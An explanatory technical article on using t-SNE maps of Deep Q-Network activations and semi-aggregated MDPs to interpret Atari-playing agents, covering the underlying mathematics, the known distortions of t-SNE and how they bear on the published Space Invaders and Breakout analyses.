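# t-SNE Maps of Deep Q-Network Activations and Semi-Aggregated MDPs

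## Deep Q-networks and ways of reducing a game to fewer states

A Deep Q-Network (DQN) is an artificial neural network that takes the most recent screens of a video game and predicts the future reward from each action open to the player. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a separate DQN for each of 49 games on the Atari 2600, an early home console, and published the work in *Nature* in February 2015 as *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. The networks played many of the games well, but each stores what it has learned in about 1.7 million numerical weights, and nobody can work out a network's style of play by reading them.

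Researchers therefore looked at what the network computes while it plays. For every game state, the last hidden layer of a DQN produces 512 numbers, called the activation vector. The t-SNE technique places many of these vectors on a plane so that similar vectors tend to be close together. Each dot on the resulting map is one moment of play. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016), from a group at the Technion in Haifa, used these maps to describe how DQNs play three Atari games. The group later condensed the maps into small graphs of the agent's behaviour, called semi-aggregated Markov decision processes (SAMDPs). Descriptions of both the maps and the graphs use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward.

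### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In an Atari game, the actions are joystick moves and the fire button, and the reward is the change in score.

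In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A single screen shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so it isn't enough to serve as a state. Mnih and colleagues formally treat the whole sequence of screens and actions so far as the state, which yields a large but finite MDP in which no state can occur twice in the same game. In practice, the network receives only the last four frames instead of the full history.

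The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones shrunk:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Mnih and colleagues set it to 0.99 for every game. At that setting, a point 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate point. The agent chooses an action every fourth frame and the console runs at 60 frames a second, so 69 steps take under five seconds. A point half a minute away counts about one per cent as much as an immediate point.

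The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. If the agent plays as well as possible from then on, Q obeys the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) )

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The state value V(s) is the highest action value in s.

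An example from Pong, the table-tennis game, shows how V can differ from the values of individual actions. When the ball is on its way to the agent's paddle, Mnih and colleagues report values of about 0.7 for every action. As the paddle starts to move up towards the ball, the value of "up" stays high and the value of "down" falls to −0.9, because moving down would now lose the point. V barely changes, since it depends only on the best action. Two states can therefore have the same high V even though a wrong move is harmless in one and loses the point in the other.

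### The 2015 network and its training

The console produces colour frames of 210 by 160 pixels. For each pixel, the preprocessing step takes the maximum over the current and the previous frame, because some games draw certain objects only on alternate frames. It then keeps only the brightness and shrinks the picture to 84 by 84. The input is a stack of four such pictures. At the start of a game, frames of zeros stand in for the missing ones.

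Three convolutional layers come next. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and computes how strongly each one responds at each position. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time, the second has 64 filters of 4 by 4 that move two at a time, and the third has 64 filters of 3 by 3 that move one at a time. After each layer, a rectifier sets negative responses to zero. The third layer's output is a 7 by 7 grid with 64 numbers in each cell. All of these numbers feed a layer of 512 rectifier units, whose outputs form the activation vector.

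The final layer is linear. For each valid action, it computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, adds a constant, and outputs the result as that action's value. Each game has between 4 and 18 valid actions. A DQN computes all the values in one pass, whereas some earlier designs took the action as an input and had to run the network once per action. The final layer also matters for studying the agent, because anything on the screen that affects the choice of action must do so through those 512 numbers.

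Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, by reducing the squared difference between them. Done naively, this tends to be unstable because successive frames resemble each other and every change to the weights also shifts the target. To make the frames in each batch less alike, Mnih and colleagues stored the latest million frames of experience and trained on random batches of 32, a method called experience replay. To keep the target steadier, they computed it with a separate copy of the network that they updated only at intervals. Each network trained on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. The architecture and settings were the same for all 49 games, and on 29 of them the agent reached more than 75% of a professional human tester's score.

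### Clipped rewards and random moves

Scores differ enormously in scale from game to game. To use one learning rate for every game, Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards during training, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and leaving zeros alone. They used the real scores only for evaluation. Zahavy and colleagues kept the clipping, so Q and V estimate the discounted number of scoring events ahead, regardless of how many points each is worth. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, however high the game score.

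Reward clipping matters a good deal in some games. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016, revised April 2017) describes a Pacman in which an ordinary brick earns 1 point, a bonus brick 5 and an occasional bonus box 100. With clipping, each is worth 1. In the submarine game Seaquest, shooting an enemy earns 20 points at first and rescuing a diver earns 50, which rises to 1,000 later in the game. Clipping removes those differences too. Mnih and colleagues had conceded that this could hurt performance.

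Reward clipping can also mislead people interpreting the agent. The draft submitted to ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, noted that states with a visible bonus box had low values and concluded that the agent had not yet learned the right value function. One reviewer asked whether the rewards had been clipped, since that "should affect the analysis". The 2017 revision attributes the low values to clipping. Because the clipped reward for a box is no higher than for a brick, a low estimate may accurately predict the reward the network trained on.

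The agent's occasional random moves are another complication. A DQN follows an ε-greedy policy, which picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of training. They set it to 0.05 for evaluation, partly to guard against overfitting. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) also kept 5% random play when they recorded their agents.

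The agent draws a random action at one step in twenty. It acts fifteen times a second, so a draw comes up about every 1.3 seconds, and a stretch of 40 steps has only a 13% chance of containing none. Atari games are deterministic, as Baram and colleagues point out, so a strictly greedy agent would always continue in the same way from the same position. The random draws break this regularity and their effects accumulate, so recordings of one agent can show similar situations leading to different outcomes. Baram and colleagues assume a deterministic policy in their model and accept that the 5% of random draws introduces errors.

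### Fewer states, or fewer decisions

In principle, one could draw a trained agent's behavior as a graph, with a node for every state and an arrow for every transition. This could help someone find the agent's weaknesses or decide when a human should take over, because a score doesn't show how the agent plays, only how well. But Baram and colleagues note that the graph would have too many states, and too long a planning horizon, for a person to understand. The Technion group recorded 120,000 states for each game, and a five-minute game can involve up to 4,500 decisions.

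State aggregation reduces the number of states by grouping those that are similar in value, in dynamics or in what the agent does there, and treating each group, or cluster, as a single state. The resulting aggregated MDP (AMDP) has clusters as its states and keeps the original actions. The horizon stays just as long, because the agent still chooses an action fifteen times a second, and most actions leave it in the same cluster. The AMDP can also lose the Markov property, since where the agent goes next may depend on which state within the cluster it occupies, and the AMDP doesn't include that information.

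How useful a grouping of states is depends on how similarity is defined. The 2017 revision includes a toy example in which an agent must walk through a maze to a green ball and return. The state consists of the agent's two coordinates and a flag that changes from 0 to 1 when it reaches the ball. Zahavy and colleagues grouped states by their position in the maze, and the clusters mixed the trip to the ball with the trip back, because both pass through the same squares. A transition out of such a cluster could belong to either trip.

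Skills attack the horizon. A skill, or option, is a course of action that lasts several steps. Formally it has a set of states where it can begin, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a probability of stopping that depends on the state or on the time elapsed. Digging a tunnel through one side of the wall in Breakout, so that the ball gets behind the bricks, would be a natural example. A semi-MDP (SMDP) keeps the original states and replaces single actions with skills of varying length. If a skill lasts k steps and the rewards r₁ to rₖ arrive along the way, its reward is

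r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ rₖ

and the value of the state where it ends enters the Bellman equation multiplied by γᵏ instead of γ. Take a skill of 40 steps that earns a single point at the very end. At γ = 0.99 its reward is about 0.68, and whatever follows counts for about 0.67 of its value. The agent has made one choice where it would otherwise have made 40.

An SMDP keeps all the original states and needs a list of skills to begin with. In the maze, colouring the arrows by skill made the agent's behaviour much easier to follow, but Zahavy and colleagues could do this only because they had trained that agent with a method that finds skills. They add that such information is rarely available, and a DQN does not supply it, since it outputs values for single actions without marking where one course of action ends and another begins. The SAMDP is an attempt to get both reductions from one grouping,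 with clusters as its states and moves between clusters as its skills.

### The papers and their dates

The founding papers appeared within little more than two years. The *Nature* paper, published on 26 February 2015, includes a t-SNE map of a DQN playing Space Invaders. *Graying the black box*, by Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (spelled "Ben-Zrihem" in the online proceedings), came out as a preprint in February 2016 and at ICML in New York that June. This version interprets the maps by hand and does not include the semi-aggregated MDP (SAMDP). One ICML reviewer's main criticism was that the method "remains largely a manual process".

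Automation followed in the same month, whether or not that criticism prompted it. *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016), a workshop paper at the same conference, used a clustering algorithm to build graphs for Breakout and Pacman and drew them over the t-SNE maps. It mostly calls the result an SMDP, although the states are clusters, and describes the work as in progress, with quantitative results still missing. Also in June 2016, Baram and colleagues added Seaquest, settled on the name SAMDP and set out how to choose among candidate models.

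The revision of April 2017 combined these lines of work and added the maze. It kept the title *Graying the black box* but lists only Zahavy, Baram and Mannor as authors, omitting Ben Zrihem. A footnote credits some of the results to three 2016 papers, led by Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Baram respectively. The reference list gives Baram's paper a different title, *Spatio-temporal abstractions in reinforcement learning through neural encoding*, and lists it as a contribution to a European workshop on reinforcement learning.

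## How t-SNE turns recorded activations into a map

### Recording the agent

To make the maps, Zahavy and colleagues recorded the trained DQN as it played. For every state it visited, they saved the 512 activations, the raw screen and the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels, an indication of which pixels most affect its value estimates. They also saved the action values, time step, reward, chosen action and a flag for the end of a game, and extracted facts such as the player's position and number of lives from the screens. Baram and colleagues numbered the states in the order the agent visited them. The activations for each game form a table of 120,000 rows and 512 columns, which covers about two and a quarter hours of play at fifteen decisions a second.

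Only the activations go into t-SNE. The other records are used afterwards to colour and filter the dots, so the layout can reflect the score, the clock or the screen image only as far as the 512 activation values encode them.

Both papers first use principal component analysis (PCA) to shorten each vector from 512 numbers to 50. PCA finds the directions along which the vectors vary most and describes each vector by its position along the top 50. This makes distances faster to compute but discards variation along the other 462 directions, and a direction with little variance can still matter to the choice of action. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, prepared measurements of gene activity in individual cells the same way and found that PCA had little influence on their maps. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*,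 compared lists of nearest neighbours rather than maps and found that PCA alone lost many of the original neighbours, particularly in large data sets.

The exact t-SNE algorithm compares every point with every other at each step, which for 120,000 states means about 14 billion comparisons. Both papers therefore use the Barnes-Hut approximation. For each point, it computes attraction only to the nearest neighbours, three times as many as the perplexity, and it treats a distant group of points as a single point when computing repulsion. Baram and colleagues set the perplexity to 30 and ran 3,000 steps. Zahavy and colleagues also made three-dimensional maps and drew the moves between states on them as arrows.

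### From distances to probabilities

t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, converts the distances between vectors into probabilities and then looks for an arrangement of dots that gives similar probabilities. For a point i with vector xᵢ, the probability of picking point j as a neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all points k other than i. The numerator is a Gaussian bell curve centred on point i, and σᵢ is its width. Each point has its own width, and the perplexity determines it:

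perplexity = 2^H, with H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

A point that spreads its probability evenly over 30 others has a perplexity of 30. The algorithm adjusts each σᵢ until the perplexity reaches the chosen value, so the curve is narrow where points are dense and wide where they are sparse. Beyond roughly the first 30 neighbours, p(j|i) is then close to zero. Averaging the two directions gives one number per pair, for n points:

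p(i,j) = ( p(j|i) + p(i|j) ) / 2n

On the plane, each point has a position yᵢ, and the similarity of two dots falls with their distance according to a Student-t distribution:

w(i,j) = 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), and q(i,j) = w(i,j) / (sum of w over all pairs)

The t distribution has a much heavier tail than a Gaussian. Similarity falls to a thousandth of its maximum at a distance of 2.6 under the Gaussian exp(−r²), but at 31.6 under the t distribution's 1/(1 + r²). A plane has far less room than a 50-dimensional space for points at moderate distances. The heavy tail lets these points move well apart on the map, which keeps them from crowding into the middle.

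The cost of an arrangement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

cost = Σ p(i,j) · log( p(i,j) / q(i,j) )

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q is zero when q equals p for every pair and positive otherwise. The algorithm usually starts with all dots at random positions very near the origin and moves them step by step to reduce this divergence.

### Four points on a plane

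Suppose four points A, B, C and D lie in ordinary space. A and B are 1 apart, C and D are 1 apart, and every distance between the two pairs is 10. With the perplexity set to 1.89, the algorithm settles on a width of about 4.9 for every point. At that width, the probability of choosing B as A's neighbor is 0.8, and the probabilities for C and D are 0.1 each. The same pattern holds for the other three points. With n = 4, p is 0.2 for A–B and for C–D, and 0.025 for each of the four cross pairs.

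Putting A and B on one spot of the plane and C and D on another, √7 ≈ 2.65 away, makes the cost exactly zero. Dots on the same spot have w = 1 and the others have w = 1/8. Counting each pair in both directions, the w values add up to 5, so q comes out at 0.2 and 0.025. Other arrangements cost more (in natural logarithms):

| Arrangement on the plane | Cost |
|---|---|
| A with B, C with D, spots 2.65 apart | 0 |
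| A with B, C with D, spots 10 apart | 0.30 |
| All four on one spot | 0.46 |
| A with C, B with D, spots 2.65 apart | 1.46 |

t-SNE gives by far the largest penalty for placing neighbouring points far apart on the map. Making the gap between points that aren't neighbours almost four times too wide adds a fifth as much penalty, which is the basic reason t-SNE tends to keep near neighbours together but preserve larger distances less accurately.

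If the pairs are moved closer, so that the distance between them is 1.1 instead of 10, they hardly stand out, since a point's partner is nearly as far away as the points in the other pair. But the algorithm narrows the bell curves to a width of about 0.22, and the probabilities are again 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The best map is therefore the same as before, with two tight spots 2.65 apart. Changing the perplexity to 1.48 makes the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and moves the spots to 4.12 apart. In this example, the distance between the clusters on the map depends on the perplexity, not on how far apart the clusters really are.

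With 120,000 states things are less extreme, but the mechanism is the same. Kobak and Berens rewrite the cost as

cost = constant − Σ p(i,j) log w(i,j) + log Σ w(i,j)

The middle term pulls a pair together in proportion to p, and the last term pushes every pair apart regardless of p. At perplexity 30, the Barnes-Hut version sets p(j|i) to zero for all but a state's 90 nearest neighbours, which make up less than 0.1% of the recording. If no state in one group is among the nearest neighbours of a state in another, p is zero between the groups, whether they differ slightly or greatly. Their distance on the map then depends on the general repulsion, the pull of other groups and the dots' starting positions.

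Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tried the method on artificial data whose structure they knew. When they made one cluster ten times as spread out as another, the two appeared about the same size on the map, because the widths σᵢ adapt to local density. They also placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed this spacing well, but lower values made the clusters look equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the spacing correctly.

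### Settings, starting positions and broken clusters

A low perplexity can also produce clusters that aren't in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 random points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, and at perplexity 2 the map seemed to show pronounced clumps. At perplexity 30 the points spread out evenly, which represents the cloud fairly. Stopping the algorithm too early gives pinched, almost one-dimensional shapes, and no fixed number of steps is enough for every data set.

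Kobak and Berens measured how much large-scale structure t-SNE loses. They used artificial data with 15,500 points in 15 clusters, which belonged to three larger classes. With the usual settings (perplexity 30 and a random start), t-SNE separated the clusters well, but it scattered clusters of the same class arbitrarily over the map, and most positions depended on the random seed. The map preserved 23% of the clusters' four nearest neighbouring clusters in the original data, while a two-dimensional PCA plot preserved all of them. However, t-SNE preserved 13% of the individual points' ten nearest neighbours, and PCA almost none.

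Near neighbours stay near only in a loose sense, since even the method that best preserves neighbours lost almost nine in ten of the exact ones. The new neighbours still come from the same region of similar points.

Kobak and Berens recommend starting from the first two principal components instead of random positions, which preserves more of the overall arrangement and makes the map repeatable. They also combine perplexity 30 with a second perplexity equal to 1% of the sample size, which pulls related clusters together but loses some fine detail. For 120,000 game states, the second perplexity would be 1,200. They consider perplexities this large computationally infeasible for data sets much larger than 100,000 points, and the Barnes-Hut program available to the Technion group was slower than the one Kobak and Berens used.

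Kobak and Berens report that the default optimisation also tends to break continuous clusters into pieces when there are well over 100,000 points. Running more steps helps, as does raising the learning rate, which scales each move of the dots. They set the learning rate to a twelfth of the number of points, which would be 10,000 for the Technion Atari recordings, compared with a common default of 200. These recordings are near the lower edge of the risky range, and their 3,000 steps are three times the usual number, so fragmentation is possible but not certain.

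The Technion group used t-SNE because, according to both Baram et al. and Zahavy et al., it is particularly good at revealing structure at many different scales in one map. Kobak and Berens confirm this for small scales. But at perplexity 30 with a random start, two large groups appearing side by side is weak evidence that the network represents them as related.

### What theory says about clusters and outliers

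Mathematicians have proved that if the input consists of well-separated, roughly round clusters, t-SNE will show them. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) studied whether clear clusters on the map imply clear clusters in the data, which matters more to someone looking at a finished map. They measured separation by the silhouette score. A point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The average over all points lies between −1 and 1. In the four-point example, the original data score 0.9 when the pairs are 10 apart and 0.09 when they are 1.1 apart, while the map scores 1 both times.

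Bergam and colleagues prove that for any data set, and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is another data set whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original's and for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible outputs at every perplexity. In the proof, adding a constant c to all the squared distances multiplies the numerator of p(j|i) and every term of its denominator by the same factor, exp(−c/2σᵢ²), so p(j|i) does not change. A large c makes all distances nearly equal in relative terms, so the clusters practically vanish from the data but remain on the map. The researchers built such a counterpart to real measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's. The order of near and far neighbours was also the same in both data sets, so the map misrepresents how strong the clustering is rather than which points are closer together.

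The cancellation is no longer exact when PCA is run first, as in the Technion procedure. Even with PCA, Bergam and colleagues found series of data sets with similar maps but very different silhouette scores, in tests on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions.

t-SNE can also hide real clusters. When all points are almost equally far apart, changing the distances by about one per cent can produce a completely different map, and adding a single point can erase a real division. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions and added one at the overall mean. It became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the map. This effect depends on distances being nearly uniform, as they tend to be in very high dimensions. Distances between DQN activations reduced to fifty principal components probably vary more, and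 a histogram would show whether they do in a given recording.

Their result on outliers probably matters more for game play. Each point must distribute its full probability among the others, so even a very remote point has some neighbours pulling it in. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large data set no finished t-SNE map can separate a point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the diameter of everything else. In practice the separation rarely exceeded 0.2 times that diameter. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary records, whereas PCA mostly kept them apart. An unusual position that the agent meets only twice in two hours is thus likely to appear beside ordinary positions, which makes the map less useful for finding the agent's weaknesses.

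### The dispute in single-cell biology

Such maps are most disputed in biology, where researchers use t-SNE and a related method, UMAP, to show which cells have similar gene activity. In about eight data sets, Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after the reduction to two dimensions. The Jaccard distance between the two lists, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common, averaged above 0.7. At 0.7, the lists share about 14 cells. The maps' rankings of which cell types lie closest to each other had a correlation of 0.4 or less with the original rankings.

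Chari and Pachter use a standard bound to show that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells within 20% of their original values would take at least 1,842 dimensions, so no two-dimensional map can come close. They also wrote a program that forces data into any chosen outline, and found that an elephant-shaped map preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that t-SNE and UMAP maps are counter-productive even for exploring data.

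Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected to judging maps only by distances. They measured how often a cell's neighbours on the map belong to the same type. For t-SNE and UMAP this was more than 90% on all three data sets, against less than 62% for the elephant and for PCA. Only 15% to 40% of a cell's exact neighbours were preserved, but the replacements came from close by. Since the cell types came from clustering, which might favour one method, they repeated the test on simulated cells of known type and reached the same conclusion.

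Lause and colleagues agree with critics of t-SNE that the maps distort distances, and they advise against using them for quantitative analysis. They defend the maps as a source of hypotheses to test on the original data. By either side's standard, Baram and colleagues' method has a problem, because it clusters the states by their t-SNE coordinates and value estimate instead of by the activations.

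Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the extra sharpness. Lause and colleagues found that silhouette scores were much higher on the map than in the original data, and they take this as a sign that the original distances are full of noise that is better left out. Bergam and colleagues would call the same change exaggeration, although they grant that ignoring a constant added to all squared distances may help filter out high-dimensional noise. The noise argument is weaker for DQNs. Gene counts vary by chance from one measurement to the next, but a trained network computes the same 512 numbers every time it receives the same four frames, so any distance between two activation vectors reflects a difference in the input, even if some differences have little effect on the agent's choice.

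Criticism of the maps has continued, along with attempts to repair them. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, published in March 2026, presents software that shows where a map stretches or squeezes the data. It lists known faults, including exaggerated differences between clusters, lost variation in density, and trajectories that don't exist. False trajectories are a problem for maps of game play because people look for trajectories on them.

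### Consecutive frames

Each state in a recorded game follows from the one before. Two consecutive inputs to the network share three of their four pictures, and the fourth usually differs only slightly. Consecutive activation vectors will therefore usually be close together, so a state's nearest neighbours may be the moments just before and after it. Thirty neighbours cover two seconds of play, and the 90 that the Barnes-Hut version keeps cover six.

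In the extreme case, every state would have neighbours only from its own stretch of the recording. The probabilities p would then describe a chain for each game, and t-SNE would draw each chain as a string. The strings would show that the game changes gradually, which is already known, but not what the agent has learned. An untrained network given the same frames would very likely produce strings too, since its outputs also change little when the picture changes little.

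t-SNE can also break a continuous string of points. When Wattenberg and colleagues ran it on points along a knotted loop, three of five runs at perplexity 2 cut the loop where the data had no gap, while all five runs at perplexity 50 agreed. Kobak and Berens also describe fragmentation in large data sets. An island on a DQN map could therefore be a distinct phase of play, a piece of one long stretch, or a single unusual game. Losing a life or starting a new level changes the screen abruptly and may well leave a true gap in the activations, but it also leaves one in the pixels.

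Baram and colleagues and Zahavy and colleagues both note that clustering algorithms normally assume independent observations, and that game states violate this assumption. They address this in the clustering step by assigning each state to a cluster together with the states around it in time. This stops states from switching rapidly between clusters, but it makes the clusters follow the recording more closely, and it doesn't change how t-SNE chose each point's neighbours. t-SNE itself doesn't assume independence, since it only lays out the points it receives, but the dependence between states makes it harder to draw conclusions from the layout.

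Because the agent rarely moves at random, different games can pass through nearly the same positions. Where dots from many games lie together, their similarity cannot come from adjacency in time. If the recording keeps the order of states and marks the end of each game, one can check this by counting how many of each state's 90 nearest neighbours come from other games. One could also exclude neighbours from the same few seconds when computing p, or keep only one state per second. The second option would leave 8,000 states but may miss quick events, such as a shot or a bounce, that fall between samples.

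### Choosing settings by eye

t-SNE provides no answer to the question of which perplexity is right, and researchers often choose the picture they find clearest. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, are unusually open about it. They trained agents to defeat simulated robots in two-player contests such as a penalty shootout. In one contest, where a blocker must stop a runner from reaching a line, the attacking agent never stood up and still won 86% of the games, against 47% for a normal opponent. To find out why the victims failed, the researchers recorded the activations of the victim's network, 128 numbers per time step, against several opponents.

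They then made t-SNE maps at perplexities of 5, 10, 20, 50, 75, 100, 250 and 1,000 and kept 250, because it gave the clearest picture of data with a moderate number of distinct clusters. Their main map covers 15,000 time steps, 5,000 against each of three opponents, so 250 is 1.7% of the total, not far from the 1% that Kobak and Berens later recommended as a second perplexity. But choosing a perplexity for its clear clusters can favour misleading maps, because Wattenberg and colleagues had shown that some perplexities produce clear clusters from noise.

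Besides making the map, Gleave and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, directly to the 128 numbers. They compared mixtures of 5 to 80 clouds by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, and by the probability each mixture assigned to activations held out from the fitting. A mixture of 20 clouds with unrestricted shapes ranked first for most pairs of contest and victim and second for the rest.

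The researchers fitted this model to the victim's activations during play against one normal opponent, then measured how probable the victim's activations against other opponents were under the model. Activations against the adversary were the least probable, and those against a randomly moving opponent were only slightly more probable. Activations against other normal opponents were almost as probable as the held-out data, except in a sumo contest between humanoids, where they were as improbable as those against the random mover. The t-SNE map also clearly separates activations against the adversary, the random mover and the normal opponent, and the mixture model supports that separation without relying on any projection.

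Gleave and colleagues also conclude from the map that the adversary spreads the victim's activations more widely than the other opponents do. The evidence for this claim is weaker, because t-SNE evens out differences in density, and a low probability under the mixture model indicates that activations are unusual but does not measure how spread out they are. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (2024) gives biologists a test that flags doubtful placements on a map, and uses it to set the parameters of t-SNE and UMAP.

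## The 2015 Space Invaders map and why states group by value

In Space Invaders, the player slides a cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of descending aliens, with a few orange bunkers for cover. Mnih and colleagues let their trained DQN play for two hours of game time, ran t-SNE on the activation vectors of the states it met, and coloured each state's dot by V, from dark blue for the lowest value to dark red for the highest. At fifteen decisions a second, the map has about 108,000 dots. They printed screenshots for some of the dots around the map.

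The DQN assigned high values both to screens full of aliens and to screens with almost none left. According to Mnih and colleagues, the agent has learned that clearing a screen brings a new wave. Half-cleared screens had lower values because they offer less immediate reward.

A rough calculation with an invented pace of play shows how discounting produces this pattern. Suppose a wave has 36 aliens, and the agent hits one every 10 steps until ten are left, then one every 30 steps because they are harder to hit. With clipped rewards, each hit is worth 1. A full screen is worth about 9.0 and a screen with ten aliens left about 3.1. The value rises to about 7.4 when one alien is left, because the next full wave is only 30 steps away.

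Screens that look alike mostly had nearby dots, as Mnih and colleagues expected. They were more interested in some exceptions, where screens that looked rather different had nearby dots and similar values. Their explanation is that the bunkers matter little near the end of a level, so the network can treat screens with and without bunkers as nearly the same situation. They call this "consistent with the notion" that the network learns representations that support adaptive behaviour. The cautious wording is appropriate because a few hand-picked examples can show that this happens but not how often.

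### Human and agent play on one map

For a second map, Mnih and colleagues gave the same DQN the screens from 30 minutes of human play, recorded its last hidden layer, and ran t-SNE on these vectors together with those from two hours of the agent's own play. Human states appear as orange dots and agent states as blue ones. The two sets had similar structure, and many of their clusters overlapped. Mnih and colleagues concluded that the DQN's representations generalise to states produced by other policies, and that the agent follows sequences of states similar to those in human play.

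The overlap is better evidence of similar play than of generalisation. Identical frames give identical activation vectors whoever is playing, so if the human and the agent reach the same positions, their dots will overlap even if the network's weights are random. Generalisation would mean that the DQN's values remain accurate in positions the agent would not have reached on its own. One could test this by letting the agent take over from positions in the human games and comparing the reward it then collects with the network's V for the starting position.

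The map is incomplete evidence that the human and the agent played similarly. It doesn't show the order of the states, so overlapping clusters cannot establish that the sequences are alike. t-SNE also tends to place rare points among common ones, so a human position unlike anything in the agent's games could end up beside the agent's dots. Counting each state's nearest neighbours among the original vectors would be more reliable. If Mnih and colleagues sampled both recordings at the same rate, a fifth of the states are human, so with perfect mixing about a fifth of any state's nearest neighbours would be human.

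Some newer displays keep the time axis. *Rastermap*, a method for visualizing recordings of many neurons, sorts a network's units instead of its states, placing units with similar activity next to each other, and plots their activity over time. Its developers applied it to variants of the DQN playing Space Invaders, Pong, Enduro and Seaquest, with ten games for each agent.

Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2026), in *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, scanned 23 people while they played Breakout, Space Invaders and Enduro. They ran the same screens through three networks trained without human data and used the activations to predict activity throughout the brain. All three networks predicted activity significantly along the pathway from visual to motor areas, which supports Mnih and colleagues' view that a DQN's activations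 carry useful information about human play. The basic DQN's predictions were significant even though it averaged only 761 points in Space Invaders, against 1,347 for the participants. However, the study compared only trained networks, so it doesn't show how much an untrained one would predict.

### What the linear output layer guarantees

The colours on the agent's map come from the same network as the positions of the dots, so some grouping by value is unavoidable. Let x(s) be the activation vector in state s. The output layer's weighted sum is then

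Q(s, a) = wₐ · x(s) + bₐ

where wₐ holds the weights for action a and bₐ is the constant. For two states s and s′, the constant cancels:

Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a) = wₐ · ( x(s) − x(s′) )

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that a dot product is never larger in size than the product of the two vectors' lengths. So

|Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)| ≤ ‖wₐ‖ · ‖x(s) − x(s′)‖

The same limit holds for V with the longest of the weight vectors. Suppose s has the higher value and a is the best action there. V(s′) is the maximum of Q(s′, ·) over all actions, so it is at least Q(s′, a), and V(s) − V(s′) is therefore at most Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a).

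If no weight vector is longer than 0.5, for example, two states whose activation vectors are 2 apart can differ in V by at most 1. Mnih and colleagues plot V during a game of Breakout. It rises from about 17 while the agent clears the lowest bricks to above 23 once the ball has broken through the wall. Under the same limit on weight length, the activation vectors at those two moments must be at least about 12 apart.

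States with nearly identical activation vectors therefore have nearly identical values, and since t-SNE roughly keeps near neighbours together, the map shows patches of similar colour. The inequality holds for any weights, including the random weights a network has before training. An untrained DQN's map, coloured by its own V, would probably also have smooth patches, but the differences in value would be tiny and meaningless.

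But the inequality only sets an upper limit, and most differences between activation vectors produce value gaps far below it. If the difference points in a random direction in 512 dimensions, the gap in an action's value is typically about 1/√512, or one twenty-third, of the limit. Two states 12 apart would then differ by about 0.27 in that action's value, not 6. For V to rise by 6 in Breakout, the activations have to change largely along the weight vectors, unless the activation vectors are much farther apart than 12. Training has to make these changes match future reward.

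One could reduce the circularity by colouring each dot according to the discounted reward the agent went on to collect, calculated from the recorded rewards. An untrained network cannot predict this reward, though its map could still show patches of similar colour if similar screens tend to lead to similar rewards.

### Equal values, distant activations

The converse does not hold, because states with equal values can have very different activation vectors. In a network with two hidden units and one action whose weights are 1 and 1, the activation vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) both give a value of 3 but are 4.2 apart. A real DQN has at most 18 actions, so its action weight vectors span at most 18 of the 512 activation dimensions. The activations can change in the other 494 or more dimensions without affecting any action value, as long as no rectifier unit goes below zero.

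Two states with the same V may even have to be far apart. In the Pong example, V barely changed while the value of "down" fell from 0.7 to −0.9. If the weight vector for "down" has length 0.5, that drop of 1.6 means the two activation vectors are at least 3.2 apart.

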